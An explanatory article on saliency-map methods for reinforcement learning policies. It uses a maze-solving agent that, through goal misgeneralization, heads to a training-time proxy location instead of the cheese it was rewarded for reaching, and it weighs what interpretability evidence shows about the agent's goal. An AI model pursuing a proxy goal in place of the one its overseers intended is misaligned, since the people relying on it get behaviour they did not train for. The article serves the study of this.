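# Saliency maps of reinforcement learning policies, and what low saliency on a goal shows

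## What is a saliency map of a policy network, and how is it computed?

A saliency map is a picture laid over the input image of a neural network. It gives each pixel, or each small region, a score for its influence on one of the network's outputs, and shows the scores as colours. Researchers developed such maps for image classifiers, whose output is a label such as "dog". A network that plays a video game or finds its way through a maze also takes in an image and puts out numbers, so the same calculation works there, and people who study these agents use the maps to say what an agent attends to. ("Attends" is loose talk for "the map is bright there". It has nothing to do with the attention layers of a transformer.)

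*Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) studies a network that moves a mouse through mazes in which a piece of cheese is the goal. In one maze, the cheese lies at the bottom left. The saliency map is bright at the mouse and over a broad area in the top right corner, but the cheese shows up only faintly. The calculation behind the map measures something much narrower than what the agent is pursuing, so low saliency on the cheese does not by itself show that the agent ignores it.

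### The network under the map

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation at each step, takes an action and gets a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's network so that actions that tend to bring more reward become more likely. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a typical maze set-up. The agent receives a colour image of an 8×8 maze, moves up, down, left or right, earns 1 for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 on each step that doesn't reach it. Trim and Grayston's network receives an image of 64×64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers.

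A policy network turns those numbers into a probability for each action. Its last layer produces one raw score per action, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for an image $x$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_a)}{\sum_b \exp(z_b)}$$

Only differences between logits matter here. Add 5 to every logit and the probabilities stay exactly as they were.

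Many agents have a second output, the value function $V(x)$, which estimates the future reward from the current observation, giving less weight to later rewards. The policy is called the actor and the value function the critic. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) studied agents that compute both with a single network, whose last layer has one unit per action, feeding the softmax, and one more unit for the value. The actor and critic therefore share every layer before the last, but they can still respond to different things in the observation. For example, when the mouse is in a corridor with only one sensible way to go, its distance from the cheese may change the value estimate a lot but have little effect on the policy.

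Some agents have no separate policy output. Their network estimates $Q(x,a)$, the expected future reward after taking action $a$, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The difference $Q(x,a) - V(x)$ is the action's advantage, which measures how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average.

The cheese's faintness on the saliency map looks suspicious because of the maze task's history. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what earned it reward in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits Hubinger, in 2019, with the idea of inducing it through a navigation task in which a location can stand in for the goal. A later implementation kept the cheese near the top right corner during training. The corner is then a proxy goal, because it coincides with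 the cheese in training but not necessarily afterwards. An agent trained this way might have learned to go to the cheese, the corner, or some mixture of the two, and would have earned much the same training reward in each case. Trim and Grayston's network belongs to this line of work, and *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) had already analyzed such a network in detail.

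The goal region is the set of pixels that show the cheese. Low saliency in this region is a property of the map and is distinct from the policy's dependence on the cheese. The policy depends on the cheese if removing, moving or replacing it changes the action probabilities in some relevant state. A deliberate change of this kind, whether to the game, the image or the network's internal activations, is called an intervention. The most informative states to test are decision squares, where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge.

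### The gradient map, step by step

The standard method comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which made maps for an image classifier with 1,000 classes. If the score of a class were simply a weighted sum of pixel values, the weights would be the map, because each weight measures how much changing its pixel changes the score. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but a weighted sum approximates it well close to a particular image (a first-order Taylor expansion). The weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels.

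For a policy the recipe goes like this.

1. Feed the network one frame and pick one output, say the logit of "right".
2. Differentiate that output with respect to every colour value of every pixel. Backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses, delivers all 12,288 derivatives in one backward pass.
3. Take absolute values, so that pushing the logit down counts as much as pushing it up.
4. Keep the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. This leaves one number per pixel.
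5. Divide by the largest number in the frame, so that the brightest pixel scores 1.
6. Blur the result a little, if it is speckled, and lay it over the frame as a colour.

Steps 1 to 4 fit in one line, with $i,j$ for the position of the pixel, $c$ for the colour channel and $a$ for the action:

$$M_{ij} = \max_c \left| \frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x_{ijc}} \right|$$

The score measures how much a tiny colour change at one pixel, in one frame, affects one output. For example, if colours run from 0 to 1 and the derivative for red at some cheese pixel is 2, raising the red there by 0.01 raises the logit of "right" by about 0.02. The score doesn't measure the effect of replacing the whole cheese with floor, which changes many pixels by a lot, or of moving the cheese somewhere else. A policy can be sensitive to these changes even when its derivatives at the cheese are close to zero. Each frame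 also has its own map, so one map doesn't cover the rest of the route, which may take the mouse dozens of steps.

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, carried the method over to game-playing agents. Their network estimates value and advantage in two separate streams, which it then combines into Q, and they wanted to know what each stream responds to. They computed

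$$\left| \nabla_x V(x) \right| \quad \text{and} \quad \left| \nabla_x A(x, a^*) \right|$$

where $A$ is the advantage, $a^*$ is the action with the highest advantage and $\nabla_x$ stands for all the derivatives with respect to the input at once. For display they put the grey game image into the green and blue channels and the saliency into the red one. In the racing game Enduro the value map is bright on the road, especially at the horizon where new cars appear, and on the score counter. The advantage map is nearly dark when the road ahead is empty and lights up when a car is directly in front.

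The two maps come from the same agent and the same frame, but they look quite different because the researcher differentiated a different output for each. Steering hardly matters on the empty road, so no pixel has much influence on which way to steer, and the advantage map is dark. This doesn't mean that the agent ignores cars in general.

### Choices that change the picture

The same agent can have different saliency maps, because computing one involves several choices, any of which can make a goal region brighter or fainter.

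The biggest decision is which output to compute the map for, and the usual choice is a logit. Simonyan and colleagues preferred raw scores to softmax probabilities when they generated images typical of a class, since a probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. For a policy, ignoring the other scores is also a drawback, because the chosen action competes with the other actions. A pixel that raises the logits of all actions by the same amount is bright on the map of any single logit but has no effect on what the agent does. A map of the difference between two logits, $z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{down}}$, leaves that pixel dark. The difference is also easy to interpret, because it equals the logarithm of the odds of "right" against "down". At a decision square, it is probably the output that best matches the question about the cheese.

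Differentiating a probability brings in something else. From the softmax formula,

$$\frac{\partial \pi_a}{\partial x_i} = \pi_a \left( \frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x_i} - \sum_b \pi_b \frac{\partial z_b}{\partial x_i} \right)$$

With two actions, the right-hand side is $\pi_a(1-\pi_a)$ times the derivative of the logit difference. This factor is 0.25 when the action's probability is 0.5 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99, so the same logit gradients produce a probability map about 25 times weaker at 0.99. Greydanus and colleagues, whose method blurs the image instead of differentiating, tried both logits and probabilities and found that logits gave sharper maps.

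A saliency map can also be computed for the value function, or critic, which estimates future reward but does not choose actions. This map shows which pixels affect the estimate. Reading it as a map of the agent's choices assumes that the actor and critic respond to the same pixels, but Greydanus and colleagues found that the regions most salient to the actor are generally very different from those most salient to the critic.

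A saliency map can keep the sign of each gradient or show only its absolute value. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a bright ball on a dark background has a positive one, though both are equally good evidence of a ball. This is a reason to use absolute values, but the map then no longer separates pixels that favour an action from pixels that count against it. *Understanding RL Vision*, an article about an agent trained on the platform game CoinRun, keeps the signs and shows two maps of the value function side by side, one for "good news" and one for "bad news". It computes these maps from a hidden layer instead of the pixels.

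Scaling may distort the map more than any other step. Each value is divided by the largest in its frame, so a pixel's brightness is only relative to the brightest pixel in that frame. If the pixels around the mouse have very large derivatives, the cheese can look dim even if its own derivative is large. Smilkov and colleagues observe that gradients usually contain a few extreme values, and that a map may come out almost entirely black unless these are capped (they cap at the 99th percentile). Scaling each frame separately also removes differences in overall magnitude between frames. The factor $\pi_a(1-\pi_a)$ above is the same for every pixel in a frame, so it cancels, and a frame in which changing the pixels would barely affect the agent's choice of action looks as vivid as one in which it would affect that choice strongly.

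Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel value before displaying it. This makes the map sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues note that if black has the value 0, a black object will always show zero saliency.

The maze network has 15 outputs but only five distinct effects. Seven outputs do nothing, and the other eight cover the four directions. A map of one output can therefore be bright at a pixel that only shifts probability from one version of "right" to another. Trim and Grayston made maps for single outputs and, for notable cases, a weighted sum of the maps for all outputs that move the mouse in a given direction. Adding the probabilities before differentiating lets opposite effects cancel, whereas taking the absolute value of each output's derivative before adding makes them accumulate. Trim and Grayston give no formula for their maps, so readers cannot tell which method they used.

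The last choice is whether to measure saliency by pixel or by object. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the scores of all pixels that belong to an object, such as the ball or the paddle in Pong, and average the totals over a fixed set of frames. Reading a total takes less visual judgment than reading a heat map, but totals favour large objects. For example, if the cheese covers 9 pixels that score 0.2 each and the floor covers 2,000 pixels that score 0.01 each, the floor's total is 20 and the cheese's is only 1.8, even though each cheese pixel scores twenty times as high as each floor pixel.

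### Other ways to score a pixel

Attribution methods divide the credit for an output among the parts of an input. Beylier and colleagues sort saliency methods into three groups: those that use gradients, those that change the image and measure how the output changes, and layer-wise relevance propagation. They all measure how much each pixel matters, but each defines "matters" differently.

SmoothGrad is the smallest departure from the plain gradient. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that much of the speckle in gradient maps comes from derivatives that jump about over distances too small to see. They moved an image along a short path to a copy that looks identical to a person and gets the same label from the network, and the derivatives at a single pixel changed considerably on the way. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, compute the map, repeat this $n$ times and average:

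$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the colour range worked well on photographs, and using more than 50 samples brought little visible improvement. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings, with 5 to 20 percent noise and about 50 samples. The resulting map looks cleaner but shows the same local quantity. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because they had no ground truth to compare them with.

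Integrated gradients change the quantity. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, often a black one. They move in a straight line from the baseline to the real image $x$ and add up the gradients on the way. For an output $F$, pixel value $i$ receives

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

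In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. The method picks up effects that the gradient at the image misses because the function is flat there. It also satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores of all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output at the image and at the baseline.

A black baseline compares the maze with no maze at all. If the baseline is instead the same maze with floor painted over the cheese, every pixel outside the goal region is equal in the two images and scores zero. By completeness, the scores of the cheese pixels then add up to exactly the change in the logit that removing the cheese would cause, so the map's total measures the effect of an intervention.

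Sundararajan and colleagues show that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to image, integrated gradients is the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, correctly notes that each of these uniqueness results fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues also give an example where reasonable methods disagree. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley-Shubik, a rival method from the economics of cost sharing, gives half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer "somewhat subjective", and it is hard to see what fact about the function could settle the matter.

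Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, drops derivatives altogether. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output score as a stock of "relevance" and hand it back through the network layer by layer, under the rule that the total stays the same at every layer. In the basic version, neuron $k$ passes its relevance $R_k$ down to each neuron $i$ that feeds it, in proportion to what $i$ contributed:

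$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to $k$. If a neuron has relevance 6 and its two inputs contribute 3 and 1, they receive relevance 4.5 and 1.5. If the contributions are 3 and −1, the shares are 9 and −3, so an input that works against the result gets negative relevance. The rule must be modified for denominators near zero. Beylier and colleagues chose LRP as their main method because its maps are sharp and need less computation than methods that run the network again for every altered image. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks that give the same output for every possible input can get different LRP maps, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to know how an agent behaves.

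The perturbation methods are closer to an ordinary experiment. Greydanus and colleagues complained that a gradient can point towards images which make no sense as game frames, and they proposed to take information away from one spot and measure what happens. Covering the spot with a grey square would bring in new edges and a new colour. They blur it instead:

$$\Phi(I, i, j) = I \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A(I) \odot M_{ij}$$

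$I$ is the current frame, $A(I)$ is a blurred copy of it, $M_{ij}$ is a soft round mask centred on pixel $(i,j)$, unrelated to the gradient map above, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The result is the original frame with one smudge. If $z$ is the list of logits for the original and $z'$ the list for the smudged frame, the saliency of the spot for the actor is

$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert z - z' \rVert^2$$

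and for the critic it is $\tfrac{1}{2}(V - V')^2$. To save time they placed smudges only at every fifth pixel in each direction, which on their 80×80 frames comes to 256 runs of the network per map. The score lumps together the changes in all the logits, so it shows that a spot matters and leaves open which action it favours. The smudge also affects only the current frame. These agents have a memory, and whatever they retained from earlier frames about the position of a ball remains intact.

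Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, remove whole objects. Their program finds each object by sliding a small template image across the screen, paints the object over in the background colour and compares the Q-values before and after:

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

Here $s$ is the original screen, $s_o$ is the screen without the object, and $a$ is the action the agent has chosen. A positive $w$ marks a "good" object, whose presence raises the expected reward, and a negative $w$ marks a "bad" one. In the paper's Ms. Pac-Man example, the gradient map shows a vague patch, while the object map shades each object separately. Of all the methods here, this one answers the question about the cheese most directly, because it measures the effect of removing the cheese. However, it measures the effect on the chosen action's Q-value,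 which can change without changing the agent's choice. Removing the cheese might lower the Q-values of all moves by the same amount, in which case $w$ would be large but the mouse would still go the same way.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) introduces SARFA, a method designed to address that weakness. It gives the example of a chess position in which White wins by a bishop move that traps a rook and a queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move worse, so the methods of Greydanus and of Iyer both mark it as salient. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move attractive. This changes the preferences among actions, so a map that combines all actions marks the pawn as salient, though it is irrelevant to the winning move.

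SARFA guards against each error with its own term. Let $\hat{a}$ be the chosen action, $s$ the position and $s'$ the position after the perturbation. A softmax over the Q-values gives the chosen action a share $P(s,\hat{a})$, and the method computes how much of that share the perturbation takes away:

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a})$$

If all moves get worse together, the shares stay put and $\Delta p$ is near zero. Next, the method leaves out the chosen action, forms a softmax over the remaining ones, and measures how far the perturbation reshuffles them, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. It turns this into $K = 1/(1 + D_{KL})$, which is 1 when the other actions keep their relative standing and falls towards 0 as they lose it. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two numbers:

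$$S = \frac{2 K \Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The harmonic mean $S$ is small whenever either $\Delta p$ or $K$ is small. With $\Delta p = 0.4$ and no disturbance among the other actions (a divergence of 0), $S$ is about 0.57. Raising the divergence to 3 lowers $K$ to 0.25 and $S$ to about 0.31. A policy network already outputs action probabilities, so these can replace the softmax over Q-values.

Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty chess players with fifteen puzzles. The players solved 57 percent of the puzzles without a map, 72 percent with a SARFA map, 41 percent with a Greydanus-style map and 25 percent with an Iyer-style map. So a map that measures slightly the wrong thing can leave people worse off than no map. But the test measures whether a map highlights the pieces a human needs to notice, so it is weaker evidence about what drove the program's choice of move.

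### Maps as part of training

Saliency maps can also be used to train agents, as well as to inspect finished ones. In *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train agents without any reward on recorded video of simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker, and later test them on tasks they have not practised. They found that the encoder, the part of the network that condenses each image into a short list of numbers, tended to respond to parts of the image that are irrelevant to how the body moves. To correct this, they use the gradient map of a value function. In each training round, they differentiate the value with respect to the image, keep the pixels with the largest gradients and mask the rest. They then train the encoder so that its output for the masked image can be used to predict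 the next state, given the action, and to predict which action led from this state to the next. The encoder is also trained on the same two predictions from the full image, and a weight $\beta$ sets how much the masked version counts.

With $\beta = 0$, which turns off the masked images and changes nothing else, the walker's average score over four tasks was 341. It rose to 439 at $\beta = 0.5$ and fell to 396 at $\beta = 1$. Each task had only four training runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gain at $\beta = 0.5$ is large. Sun and colleagues attribute the decline at $\beta = 1$ to excessive focus on the salient regions, which makes the encoder worse at capturing how the body moves. If they are right, the agent needed some of the pixels that the value gradient ranked too low to keep.

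## What did saliency maps of a maze-solving agent show about its goal?

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the kind of maze network that Trim and Grayston later examined. They modified the Maze game from Procgen, a collection of 16 games with randomly generated levels. Their version, Maze I, always puts the cheese in the upper right corner instead of at a random spot. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and then put the cheese at random spots again. The agent still found its way around the mazes, but it went to the upper right corner instead of the cheese.

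The training reward could not have corrected this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines a level as non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, and every training level of Maze I is non-distinguishing. A few exceptions wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose total reward runs from 0 to 1, a share $\alpha$ of the training levels separates the cheese from the corner, and training stops at some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 on each separating level and nothing on the others, so its average is at most $\alpha$ below the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can stop at this policy. This would be possible, for example, with one separating maze in 200 and a tolerance of 1 percent. The theorem shows only that training can produce such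 a policy, so one has to examine the trained agent to find out whether it did.

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks with the cheese at a random spot inside a region in the corner, and varied the region's size. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large. With a one-square region, an agent can collect every reward without responding to the cheese, while with a five-by-five region it does best if it can locate the cheese for the last few steps. Trim and Grayston do not say which region size was used to train their network, but they examine a layer that *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* had singled out in the five-by-five network, so it may be the same one.

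The maze lies on a grid of 25×25 squares, which the network receives as an image of 64×64 pixels. A square is therefore about 2.6 pixels wide, and the cheese takes up about seven of the 4,096 pixels. The network has no memory and receives only the current frame.

In the maze, three of the network's 15 outputs mean "left" and three mean "right", while "up" and "down" have one each. A network that picked its outputs at random would therefore go left 20 percent of the time and up only 7 percent. Trim and Grayston write that this redundancy was deliberate, to make generalization harder. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, who built Procgen, give a more mundane reason in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019): all 16 games share one set of actions and one image size so that the same training program can run them all.

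### The maps, one by one

Trim and Grayston first removed the cheese from a maze and found that the network gave "up" a probability of more than 80 percent. They take this as a sign that the agent heads for the top right corner even when there is no cheese. Their evidence is the probability, since a saliency map of a frame without cheese can't show anything about the cheese. But they don't report the probability of "up" in the same position with the cheese present, so we can't tell how much the cheese affected that choice. Every training maze also contained cheese, so an image without any differs from those the network was trained on.

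Trim and Grayston noticed that the agent might simply have learned to go up. Routes to the upper right corner contain many upward moves, so a preference for "up" would have helped in training. To check, they used a maze where the agent can go up or left, and left is a step closer to "the goal". The agent goes left with a probability of 96 percent, so it doesn't simply go up in every maze. However, "the goal" could mean the cheese or the corner. If it means the corner, the agent is following a route that begins with a step to the left. If it means the cheese, the agent has chosen the cheese over its usual direction, which would be evidence that it doesn't ignore cheese. Trim and Grayston give no saliency map for this maze.

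In the maze with the faint cheese at the bottom left, the network gives "right" a probability of 69 percent. Trim and Grayston write that the agent recognizes the cheese "to a minimal extent". The 69 percent is hard to interpret without knowing the probability when the cheese is removed. If removing the cheese raised it to 95 percent, the log odds of "right" against everything else would rise from 0.8 to 2.9. That is a big effect, yet the agent would usually go right in both cases. So the agent's move towards the corner is compatible with either a strong dependence on the cheese or none.

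The bright area at the top right of the map could reflect a response to cheese in that part of the image rather than a separate attraction to the corner. If this is a gradient map, an empty floor pixel's score measures how much a tiny change in its colour would change the output. During training the cheese was always in or near that corner, so the network may have become very sensitive to anything slightly cheese-coloured there. The map would look the same under either explanation.

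### Is the corner a step on the way to the cheese?

Trim and Grayston tested whether the agent moved right because the cheese was too far away, using a maze in which the agent is equally far from the cheese and from the top right boundary. The agent still moves right, away from the cheese, although they report "high activation near the cheese" on the saliency map. They found this unintuitive. They did not think the agent was disoriented, since earlier work had shown such agents reaching the corner without wandering into dead ends.

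A saliency map can highlight the cheese even when the agent moves away from it. The cheese might be raising the probability of moving towards it, but not by enough to stop the agent from heading to the corner. High saliency on a goal therefore doesn't show that the agent is pursuing it, nor does low saliency show that the agent is ignoring it.

The maze is a doubtful example of this, though. Trim and Grayston report high activation near the cheese, but a few sentences later they write that the cheese "shows minimal activation via the saliency maps". Perhaps they are referring to the earlier maze, or mean that the area around the cheese is bright but the cheese itself is not. They also give no probability for the move to the right.

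They considered two readings of these results. One is goal misgeneralization, with the corner as the proxy goal. The other is that the corner is a subgoal, and the agent plans to continue from there to the cheese. The subgoal reading would explain how an agent that wants the cheese could walk away from it. If this reading is correct, the mouse should turn towards the cheese once it is in the corner.

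To test whether the top right corner is a subgoal, the agent, a mouse, starts there, with the cheese at the bottom left and the route to it starting on the left. The cheese is faint on the saliency map. The agent moves down with a probability of about 51 percent, and its outputs for "left" add up to less than 10 percent, below the 20 percent that random outputs would give. This counts against the subgoal reading, because the agent has reached the supposed subgoal and does not go on to the cheese.

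The network's design gives another reason to doubt the "corner first, then cheese" reading. Langosco and colleagues list neither a recurrent layer nor a stack of earlier frames, so the network can't record that the mouse has already visited the corner. The generated mazes have no loops, so a mouse that passes the turning to the cheese on its way to the corner must later walk back over the same squares. On each square, the network receives the same image as before, apart perhaps from the way the mouse faces, and the same image gives the same action probabilities. A policy that reliably goes towards the corner from such a square will therefore turn the mouse around on its way back. This makes it close to impossible for the mouse to go to the corner first and then the cheese, unless the cheese lies beyond the corner.

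The misgeneralization reading is still possible, but the maze with the mouse in the corner is only weak evidence for it. An agent whose goal was the corner could stay there, since almost half of its outputs do nothing, but this one leaves about half the time. At least 39 percent of the probability goes to "up", "right" and doing nothing, all of which keep the mouse in place if it really is in the corner square. Neither reading predicts this mixture. The most likely reason for it is that training never put the mouse in the corner with the cheese on the other side of the maze, so the network had no chance to learn what to do there. Reaching the cheese ended the episode, so a mouse in the corner during training had either finished or was within a few squares of finishing.

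### How strong is the evidence?

Trim and Grayston draw most of their conclusions about the corner from action probabilities, and one could reach much the same conclusions without the saliency maps. The maps add the claim that the cheese has little influence on the decision, but the evidence for that claim is weak.

Each layout is a single maze with the mouse in a single position. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* reports that a network of this kind goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, so low saliency on the cheese in one layout is weak evidence about other layouts.

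The meaning of "faint" is also unclear without a formula for the maps. The map for the bottom-left maze may be for one of the three outputs for "right" or for all three combined, and the cheese could look different in each case.

Calling the cheese's saliency "minimal" is also a judgment by eye, with no control patch for comparison. A researcher could add up the saliency over the seven or so cheese pixels and compare the total with that of equally large patches of floor, some near the mouse and some far from it. If the cheese scored ten times as high as floor at the same distance from the mouse, "minimal" would be misleading, however dim the cheese looked beside the mouse. The mouse is another natural comparison. It is about as large as the cheese but appears bright, so small size alone doesn't make an object faint.

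The most useful addition would be a pair of saliency maps for mazes that differ only in the cheese, with the same walls and mouse position, and the action probabilities for both. Trim and Grayston could edit mazes by hand, and they removed the cheese from one. Publishing the action probabilities from before the removal would have made this a small test of whether the agent's actions depended on the cheese.

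### Looking for the cheese inside the network

Trim and Grayston also looked at the network's early layers. A convolutional layer turns the image into a stack of new images, called channels or feature maps, each showing where some small pattern occurs. In the first layer, the channels respond to walls, paths and corners, and none is active specifically at the mouse or the cheese. In a layer of the next block, they found several channels that are active close to the mouse, but none with a similar focus on the cheese. They suggest that the agent may never have needed to detect the cheese, because it was always in much the same place, or that the network may detect it only in deeper layers. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* supports the second explanation, as it found channels that track the cheese about halfway through the network.

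In a later analysis, Trim and Grayston looked at all the first layer's channels together. The layer produces 64 numbers at every pixel, one per channel. They treated each pixel as a point with 64 coordinates and grouped the points that lie close together. Every group they found related to the mouse, the cheese, straight paths or corners. So the first layer does separate cheese pixels from the rest, although no single channel does, which is why they had missed this when looking at channels one at a time. For example, a cheese pixel might share a middling value in one channel with many wall pixels and a low value in another with many floor pixels, while no other pixel has both values.

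The grouping took some work by hand. One standard clustering algorithm put every mouse pixel in a class of its own, and another scattered the mouse pixels among unrelated classes. The cheese pixels were also spread out, and the results for them were much the same. Trim and Grayston had to identify the points by checking them against the input image, which they did for one maze.

*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) provides a cleaner measurement on a different network trained on the Procgen maze. It uses a linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's activations, fitted to detect whether there is cheese at one particular position. The dataset contains 2,000 mazes with cheese at that position and 2,000 without any cheese. The probe reaches an F1 score of 99.88 percent on the output of the first convolution. F1 combines missed cheese and false alarms into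 one number, and 100 percent is perfect.

The probe's success at the first layer is unsurprising. That layer only takes weighted sums of small patches of the image, and the cheese has its own colour, so the information very likely gets through whether or not the agent uses it. The result on the action logits is more interesting, because the probe still scores 81 percent there, against 67 percent for always predicting yes. In that network, at least, some information about the cheese reaches the numbers that determine the move.

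## Does the maze agent use the cheese after all?

The agent does use the cheese in most mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues tested a network from the same family as Trim and Grayston's on 5,239 mazes where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71 percent of them. They also changed the network's activations to find out how the cheese affects the mouse's choice. Some of the team had already published parts of this work as forum posts, which TurnTrout (2023) collected in the series *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network*.

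"The agent uses the cheese" can mean three things. The network *represents* the cheese if its activations contain information about where the cheese is. The policy *depends* on the cheese if an intervention on the cheese can change its action probabilities. The agent *pursues* the cheese if it goes there across many layouts, including ones where the corner lies in another direction. Pursuit requires dependence, and dependence requires representation, but neither implication holds in reverse.

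*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model whose route seems to depend on an object it isn't pursuing. The model had to navigate a grid to a goal square, and some grids also contained a key that opened nothing. The model reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 percent, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

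### Is it the same network?

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks with the same design but different regions where the cheese could appear, from a single square up to fifteen-by-fifteen. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the five-by-five network.

Trim and Grayston never name their network, but it is probably the five-by-five network. They write that it is a pretrained one from this work with 15 convolutional layers, which is true of the whole set. The best clue is that they chose to examine "the layer with channel 55", the channel that Mini and colleagues made famous. Separately trained networks start from different random weights, so the channel that tracks the cheese in one could be number 12 in another. Choosing a layer because it contains channel 55 therefore makes most sense if their network is the one Mini and colleagues studied. Trim and Grayston also thank Turner, Mini and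 Grietzer for their guidance, but they don't report that channel 55 responds to the cheese in their network.

How to interpret the faint cheese in Trim and Grayston's saliency map depends on which network they mapped. Mini and colleagues found that the one-by-one and two-by-two networks did not pursue cheese outside the top right five-by-five region. If Trim and Grayston mapped one of these, the map could be correct to show cheese at the bottom left only faintly, but the five-by-five network usually gets the cheese.

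### Channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze, so the layer has 32,768 activations. Each cell corresponds to about one and a half maze squares in each direction.

Mini and colleagues put the cheese in different places in the same maze and looked at the activations. Channel 55 has positive values around the cheese, and these move when the cheese moves. They found 11 such channels by visual inspection, so the network represents the cheese's position in more than one of them.

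This is good evidence that the network represents the cheese, but it doesn't show that the policy depends on that representation. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* makes the general point that probing and attribution provide only correlational insights. The high probe scores it reports could occur even if later layers discarded the information. The network can therefore represent the cheese clearly even when the cheese is faint on a saliency map. The map measures influence on an output, and information halfway through the network may have little influence on the chosen action's logit.

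### Swapping activations between mazes

To test whether the agent depends on the cheese, Mini and colleagues used resampling, which replaces some of the agent's activations in one maze with activations from another.

1. Run the network on maze A with the mouse at the decision square, and note the most likely action.
2. Generate maze B, with different walls but with the cheese in the same place as in maze A. Run the network on maze B and store the activations of the 11 channels.
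3. Run the network on maze A again. When the calculation reaches the layer with the 11 channels, overwrite them with the stored values and leave the other 117 channels alone.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the most likely action has changed.
5. Repeat the procedure with a maze B that has its cheese somewhere else.

If the 11 channels carry only the position of the cheese, replacing their activations in maze A with those from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Using activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the network act as if the cheese in maze A had moved.

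Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40 percent when the cheese was elsewhere, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The 11 percent means that the channels also carry information other than the cheese's position, as Mini and colleagues acknowledge. The difference of 29 percentage points roughly measures how often the cheese's position, as carried by these channels, decides the move. The policy may well depend on the cheese more than this, since the other 117 channels still came from maze A and could contain the true position.

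A second measurement gave a weaker result. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the position of the cheese makes a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels. The effect is small, though, and Mini and colleagues describe it as somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's position. Averaging may be part of the reason. Most squares in a maze are corridors where the mouse has one sensible way to go, so a swap that reverses the choice at the decision square but has no effect on a hundred corridor squares barely changes the average.

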